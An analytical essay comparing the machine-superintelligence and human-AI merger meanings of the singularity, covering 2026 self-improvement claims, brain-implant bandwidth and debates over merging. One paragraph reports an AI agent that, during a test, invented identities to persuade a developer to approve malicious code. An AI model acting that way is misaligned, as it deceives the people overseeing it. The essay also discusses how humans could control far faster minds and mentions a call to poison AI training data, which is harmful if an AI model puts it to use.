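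Vinge's claim about foresight appears less often in these definitions than his claim about machines. Only Riemer and Peter clearly include it. The other reports from July are about control, which differs from foresight. Astronomers can predict an eclipse but not control it, and a person can switch off a chess program without knowing its next move. Someone who knows only the July definitions might expect the singularity to be dangerous but not incomprehensible.

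Measuring the shift properly would require a large collection of dated texts. Searching for the word would not distinguish between its two meanings, so someone would have to read and classify each passage. They would also have to decide whether to count fifty reprints of one article as fifty uses or as one.

### How far machines were improving themselves in 2026

Vinge's definition requires a greater-than-human mind but not self-improving machines, whereas most of the 2026 claims rely on self-improvement. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) defines the singularity as "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution". That is a low threshold if any help from AI counts, since chip designers have for decades used computers to design better ones, as Kurzweil pointed out. Full recursive self-improvement would be a much higher threshold, because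 AI would have to produce a series of increasingly powerful successors with little human guidance.

Axios reports that the industry had not reached that stage, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. But AI systems were beginning to automate parts of the research and make original discoveries. OpenAI said that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. If that is true, Altman was right that systems able to produce novel insights would probably arrive in 2026.

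Investors and researchers were also preparing for AI that does more to improve itself. The AI researcher Lilian Weng had joined OpenAI to lead its work on recursive self-improvement, and a startup called Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving to start Discovery Loop, which planned to use its automated research system first on its own AI designs. These decisions show what well-informed people expect, but heavy investment doesn't guarantee that a technology will work.

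Axios also gives examples of worrying autonomy, including an Anthropic agent that, during a test, invented identities to persuade a real developer to approve malicious code. Such behaviour is relevant to whether people can control AI, but it does not show that AI is improving itself, since a system can deceive someone without becoming more capable.

Riemer and Peter deny that the models improve themselves. Once engineers finish training a language model, its billions of internal values stay fixed, so the model that broke into Hugging Face was the same afterwards. A more capable model needs another training run, with tens of thousands of chips, a lot of energy and new data that people have curated. Models can write code or generate training data for this, but people start and direct the work.

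Riemer and Peter are correct about fixed values, but this does not rule out the process Good described, in which a machine designs a better machine and need not change itself. A model could keep the same values and still design its successor, just as an engineer can design a faster computer without becoming a faster thinker. Their stronger argument is that people still direct each round, and the evidence from Axios supports it.

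Anthropic expected people to do less of the work of building AI. According to Axios, the company said Claude was already helping to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering.

The part of research that AI does not speed up would limit how much faster the whole could go, as in Thorstad's bottleneck argument. If AI eliminated a quarter of the time that research takes, and the rest took as long as before, research would run 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast. If it eliminated 99 percent, research would run 100 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because this calculation leaves out any help that AI gives with the work people still lead.

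By late November, no AI had developed its successor fully autonomously, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reports that this was not inevitable, though Anthropic was delegating a growing share of development to AI agents. A warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that "superintelligence is arriving" prompted the article. Wang thought forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He was describing much the same future as Musk, but he said it was still to come and used Bostrom's word for it, "superintelligence".

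The proof that had prompted Musk's November post was also uncertain. Common Dreams describes Alpöge's claim as unverified. Outlook India reports a smaller result, in which an unreleased version of Claude raised a related mathematical bound from 41.6 to 67.2 percent while trying to prove the hypothesis. Two mathematicians examined that result. The hypothesis remained unsolved.

Even a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not have shown what Musk claimed. A machine that found one would have outdone every mathematician who has tried, but superintelligence means surpassing people at nearly all intellectual work. LeCun's examples, driving and handling objects, are largely physical skills, so a machine could be poor at them and still surpass people at everything Good would have called intellectual.

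There was far less evidence for a merger of humans and technology. Marcus expects brain-computer interfaces to improve greatly but thinks they may need many decades, or even centuries, to do what Kurzweil imagines. Altman once called the merge our best hope, but in 2025 he still treated true high-bandwidth interfaces as a future breakthrough. A year later he announced that the singularity had begun, though people still used AI by typing and talking to it.

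## What the merger meaning leaves out

In one hypothetical 2040, an AI has redesigned itself through dozens of generations and makes discoveries no scientist can follow, but nobody has a brain implant. In another, everyone has an implant that gives them perfect recall of every name, face and page they have seen, yet no person or machine reasons better than the most capable people do today.

By Vinge's definition, there is a singularity in the machine case but not in the implant case. By short definitions that mention only merging, which are common in the press, the results are reversed. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, for example, defines the singularity as "the melding of human consciousness and AI". The results under Kurzweil's own definitions differ from both.

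| Definition | Machine case | Implant case |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes | No |
| Short press version | No | Yes |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Partly: change is very rapid, but nobody merges | No: the merger has barely started |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | No | No: people gain memory, not millions of times more computing power |

The press version therefore includes a future that Kurzweil would not call a singularity. A book review from the Cato Institute calls the singularity a metaphor for the merger, but avoids this mistake by also mentioning the millionfold increase in computing power.

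The implant case is not very far from the present. Torres (2026) points out in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that most people can no longer recite their friends' phone numbers because their phones store them. Storing the numbers in an implant instead would be convenient, but it is hard to see that as a break in history.

### What a short definition can lose

The most basic omission is the cause, superhuman machines, which Kurzweil always kept in his explanation. In an imagined conversation in his 2005 book, Charles Darwin remarks that machines at the human level will need no human designers, which "closes the loop", and the legendary machine-breaker Ned Ludd replies that humans would then be out of it. *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*, an article by Kurzweil, promises a merger in its title but warns in the line beneath that "our intelligent creations will soon eclipse us"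 and will eventually be eclipsed by their own creations. Someone who remembered only the title would miss this warning, which is close to Good's intelligence explosion.

The press version of the singularity often leaves out its cause. PC Gamer mentions Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029, but as a separate prediction. The magazine's definition alone does not explain why merging people with AI would transform the world.

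Kurzweil softens the limit on foresight but keeps it. In 2024 he wrote that he used the metaphor because it captures "our inability to comprehend such a radical shift" with our current intelligence, and he admitted that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like afterwards. In his account, people overcome this limit by changing themselves. George, the machine intelligence of 2048 in the 2005 conversation, assures Molly that she will be able to understand what he is doing if she really wants to, though she would have to be enhanced first.

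A definition that mentions only merging has no such limit, and it can make the future sound familiar. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the TED conference in 2026 that people would adopt brain chips much as they adopted smartphones, according to the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). A colleague gets one first, you hold out for a while, and eventually you give in. That may be a good forecast of how implants would spread, but it doesn't cover what people would do with them. Someone who predicted in 2000 that nearly everyone would carry a smartphone could still have failed to foresee how social media would affect politics.

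The question of who controls events afterwards can also disappear, because a merger seems to leave only one party. The AI researcher Stuart Russell calls this question the "gorilla problem". Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes him as saying that humans control other species because of their intelligence, so making something smarter than yourself could be a bad idea. Vinge had made a similar point, that Good's ultraintelligent machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

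Kurzweil recognized this problem, writing in 2006 that "superintelligence by its nature cannot be controlled." But in the same article he supported giving up only a few narrow capabilities, such as devices that reproduce in the wild without human override. He thought broader restrictions would hold back economic progress and be unethical, given the disease and poverty technology could relieve. These positions are hard to reconcile. If nobody can control a superintelligence once it exists, people can influence it only before they build it, which strengthens the case for restrictions at that stage.

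The merger meaning leaves out speed, which is central to Kurzweil's account. He asked readers to imagine 1,000 scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. One calendar year would be like a millennium to them. If they were a million times faster, he wrote, an hour would produce a century of progress. The arithmetic is right, since a million hours is about 114 years, but progress would be that fast only if the scientists never had to wait for an experiment or a delivery.

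Merging, by contrast, could happen at any speed. The implant case could take ten years or three hundred and still be a singularity in the press's sense. Governments need years to write laws and negotiate treaties, so they could cope far more easily with a change that took centuries.

It is also useful to be able to check whether the event has happened. When Molly asks how she will know the singularity is coming, Kurzweil's character jokes that she will have a million emails in her inbox, and she replies that she is nearly there already. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* describes his singularity as "somewhat hard to pin down by design". That is a little unfair, since he gives a date and a size for the change.

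The predicted gain in intelligence is hard to measure. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil's prediction that people will multiply their "effective intelligence a billion fold", while TWiT's *Beyond AGI* reports that they will become "a million times smarter". No intelligence test allows one person to score a million times as high as another. Investigators could instead count the computing power attached to each brain, but that would rise gradually. Going from the thousandfold gain that Kurzweil expects in the 2030s to the millionfold gain of 2045 takes ten doublings, or about thirteen years at the sixteen-month pace he reports, and nothing would distinguish the last doubling from the one before it.

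Vinge's event is also hard to check, as the arguments of 2026 showed, but people can at least test a machine on many kinds of problems and compare its results with the best human ones. A merger could be easier to check if the definition specified a device, because hospitals could count the operations. The short press versions don't specify one. Torres argues that humans have been merging with technology since *Homo habilis* made stone tools, and also mentions pacemakers and cochlear implants. With a definition that loose, people could say at any time that the merger has already happened or that it is still to come.

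Kurzweil's full account keeps the cause, the speed and the question of control. It weakens the limit on foresight, and only the checkable event is hard to fit into it. A reader who sees only the short version may miss all five.

### Would merging keep people in charge?

Many people find merging attractive because it seems to solve the problem of controlling AI. Kurzweil writes that once people connect their brains to the cloud, AI will become "an extension of ourselves" rather than a competitor. Altman hoped in 2017 that humans and machines would form one team.

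One difficulty is the difference in speed between people and machines. In Vinge's example of a prisoner and slow-witted masters, the prisoner thinks a million times faster than the masters, and Kurzweil thought that even the circuits of 2004 would let a machine built like a brain think at least that much faster than a person. In the second a person might take to respond, such a machine would do a million seconds' worth of human thinking, or about 11.6 days' worth. The table also gives a ratio of a thousand.

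| What the person does | Machine time at 1,000 times human speed | Machine time at 1,000,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Responds in one second | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
| Thinks for one minute | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| Sleeps for eight hours | 11 months | 913 years |

The ratio of a million compares electronic circuits with neurons, and a real AI might need many circuit operations for each thought. People can also control machines much faster than themselves, such as ordinary computer chips that switch billions of times a second, but they do so without approving each operation. They couldn't approve each decision of a mind that lived through eleven days between question and answer, so they would have to give it good aims in advance and trust it in between, as they would with a superhuman machine in a data centre.

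The capacity of the link between brain and machine matters too. Vinge wrote in 1993 that even 100 bits per second (one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question) would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to choose from menus. He thought a connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. Engineers have now measured some real links, most of them much slower.

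The highest rate comes from Connexus, an implant made by Paradromics. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2025) report in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* that it passed 200 bits per second in a preclinical benchmark, which did not involve human patients. They estimate about 10 bits per second for electrodes on the surface of the brain and about 1 for devices inside a blood vessel. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims that Connexus is over 20 times faster than the first reported performance of Neuralink's implant. Live in the Future's *421 Electrodes Just Outperformed 1,024*, a less authoritative source, gives Neuralink 8 to 10 bits per second in human use, which is consistent with that claim.

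Other teams measure the speed of their implants in words rather than bits. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes two people with paralysis who typed at up to 22 words a minute through implants from the BrainGate research consortium. They typed each letter on a virtual keyboard by attempting the finger movement assigned to it. At the top speed, equal to 110 characters a minute, 1.6 percent of words were wrong, according to Neuroscience News' *Investigational Brain Implant Restores High-Speed Communication*. The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* reports that Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, used a speech implant for more than 3,800 hours over two years without researchers present, averaging 56 words a minute.

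If each character is one of 27 equally likely symbols (the letters and a space), it carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits. Converting these speeds into bits at that rate gives upper limits, because letters in real English are partly predictable.

| Link | Bits per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slow link to help stroke patients | 100 | Vinge's suggestion, 1993 |
| Link through the optic nerve | About 1,000,000 | Vinge's estimate, 1993 |
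| Connexus | More than 200 | Preclinical benchmark, 2025 |
| Neuralink | 8 to 10 | Reported human use |
| BrainGate typing | At most about 9 | Calculated from 110 characters a minute, 2026 |
| UC Davis speech | At most about 22 | Calculated from 56 words a minute at five characters a word, 2026 |

None of the human figures reaches the lower of Vinge's two numbers, although these implants already help patients a great deal. Connexus passed it only in the preclinical benchmark, and even 200 bits per second is one five-thousandth of his optic-nerve estimate. The comparison is rough because the optic nerve carries signals into the brain, while these implants read signals out. Neuroscience News reported in June 2026 that surgeons had implanted Connexus in a human patient for the first time, so a human figure may follow.

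Better electrodes may not help much if people make decisions slowly. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* discusses a 2024 paper by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who estimate that human senses take in about a billion bits per second but that behaviour puts out only about 10. Paradromics, which sells and promotes fast implants, disagrees that this limits what implants can do. A fast link could show a person more. But if Zheng and Meister are right about behaviour, a person can decide at most ten bits per second, which is enough to choose one of 1,024 options. Whoever prepares those options has most of the power, and in that second a machine running a million times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 11.6 days to prepare them.

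Kurzweil would answer that the machine part of a person's own mind can do the fast thinking. The person then stays in charge only if that part pursues the person's goals, and somebody has to ensure that it does. The control problem still exists within the mind, and the connection may make it worse. If a link can write to the brain as well as read from it, a badly designed machine could change its user's goals instead of acting against them.

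The order in which the technologies arrive also matters. In 2006 Kurzweil expected the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025 and strong AI (AI that exceeds human thinking) around 2029. People would have had the tools for merging slightly before they needed them. His 2024 timetable puts AI first, so people would face superhuman AI before they could enhance themselves. They would also have to trust that AI enough to let it help design their brain implants. If they could already trust it that far, they would have less need to merge with it to keep it under control.

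Merging could still help in a less dramatic way. An inspector whose implants gave them better memory and faster access to data would be better at checking an AI. They would not need to match the AI's speed, only to notice problems that other people would miss. This advantage would shrink if AI improved faster than the implants did.

### Successors, values and separate selves

A defender of the merger meaning can reply that Vinge's definition leaves out who becomes superhuman, which most people care about. The definition covers both a future in which superhuman machines have killed everyone and one in which people have become superhuman themselves. Someone deciding whether to welcome the singularity may care more about who humanity's successors are than about how intelligent they are. Vinge himself thought the best outcome he could hope for was that humans would become their own successors.

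This is a good reason to ask about merging, but not to define the singularity by it. Vinge's definition can cover both a future in which people merge with the machines and one in which the machines arrive and nobody merges with them, and people can still say which they prefer. A definition that requires a merger would leave us without a word for the second future.

The merger view's best argument about values depends on change being gradual. A person who merges with technology already has human values, while engineers who build a mind from scratch have to find a way to give it some. If each enhancement is small, the person can check whether they still care about the same things before accepting the next one, and an observer could notice a mistake while it is still reversible.

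Small changes can add up, however. Suppose each enhancement leaves 99 percent of a person's values as they were. About 82 percent would remain after 20 enhancements and about 37 percent after 100. Nobody can count values like this, but the example shows how a person could approve every step without approving the end result, especially if the steps also affect their judgment. Values also change gradually in ordinary life, and few adults regret losing the priorities they had at six. Gradual change may preserve a continuous person without preserving that person's values, and only some people will find that reassuring. It also takes time, and a rival AI improving at machine speed might not leave enough of it.

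The merger view also leads people to ask whether an enhanced person is still the same person, a question that a definition concerning only machines does not raise. Discussions of intelligent machines can also address identity. Chalmers (2016) argues that an intelligence explosion would itself raise hard questions about values, consciousness and personal identity. Vinge discussed the same problem in 1993.

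Vinge suggested that there may be rules for telling oneself from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. With a fast enough link, two minds might no longer be separate. By this test, today's implants are far from a merger. Conversation usually runs at around 150 words a minute, so talking connects two people more closely than Harrell's implant connects him to his computer.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) points out that technologists usually imagine merging as adding more minds, while science fiction often shows it reducing the number. In Greg Egan's story "Closer", two lovers swap bodies, map their brains onto each other and end up as a single undifferentiated being. The essay imagines "a new kind of singularity" in which only one person remains. Stories are weak evidence about what people would choose, but they reveal an ambiguity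 in Altman's hope for one team. Members of a team can disagree or leave, but a single merged mind has no separate members, so it could control everything while none of the people who went into it controlled anything.

### Torres and Phoenix on the push to merge

Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, published a much harsher criticism of merging in The Nation in July 2026. Torres accepts pacemakers, cochlear implants and electrodes for Parkinson's disease because they improve human life as it is, but objects to technology that would turn people into "digital posthumans", minds that exist as software, never age and can share memories so freely that the boundaries between them break down. Torres thinks such beings would belong to a new species, so creating them would replace humanity rather than enhance it.

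It is hard to say exactly where enhancement ends, since Kurzweil's patient could receive one small implant after another. But Kurzweil gives Torres some support. In the 2006 article where he argued that machine intelligence should still count as human, he also wrote that people would become "more 'machine' than 'human'" and that real longevity would require leaving biological bodies entirely. Torres can reasonably ask what, apart from the name, would still be human about such people.

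Torres also asks who would own the computers that digital minds run on, and who would get to merge. The article's answer is that tech billionaires will never let everyone else join them, because they already live in gated communities and build bunkers. This is weak evidence, since these billionaires got rich by selling products to as many people as possible. The question about ownership is stronger. A person whose memory or reasoning ran partly on a company's computers would depend on that company to keep the computers running, and might have little choice about the price.

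According to Torres, the merge is already visible in how people rely on AI for schoolwork, companionship and tedious tasks. Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to generate a whole assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. This shows that the practice was well known, but not how many students had done it, because a few notorious cases could produce the same result. Dependence is also different from merging. A student who can't write an essay without a chatbot has a real problem, as does a driver who can't find the way home without a map, but neither has merged with the tool.

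The article uses "singularity" in both senses. It first describes Kurzweil's singularity as the time "when humans merge with machines", and later refers to triggering the singularity by creating superhuman AIs. The two dangers call for different remedies. Torres recommends boycotts, protests, regulating the AI industry, and poisoning the data that AI companies train on. These measures might delay a superhuman machine but would do much less to stop a medical company from selling memory implants.

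Phoenix, an advocate of merging, answered part of this in a TED talk he gave before Torres's article appeared. He described the merger of humans and AI as the next major transition and expected implants to spread from one colleague to another. If he is right, merging will not remain a privilege of billionaires. Smartphones became cheap enough for billions of people, which is encouraging, but brain surgery is harder to mass-produce.

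Phoenix's answer makes another of Torres's worries worse. He said that "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with", so people who don't want an implant may feel they have to get one. Torres fears a transition that happens "whether you and I want this or not", and quotes Kurzweil as saying that people who refuse to upgrade won't be around for long to influence the debate. Wide access protects people from being left out but not from being pressured to join. A law against firing workers who refuse implants would reduce that pressure, but it would not slow down the AI in the machine case.
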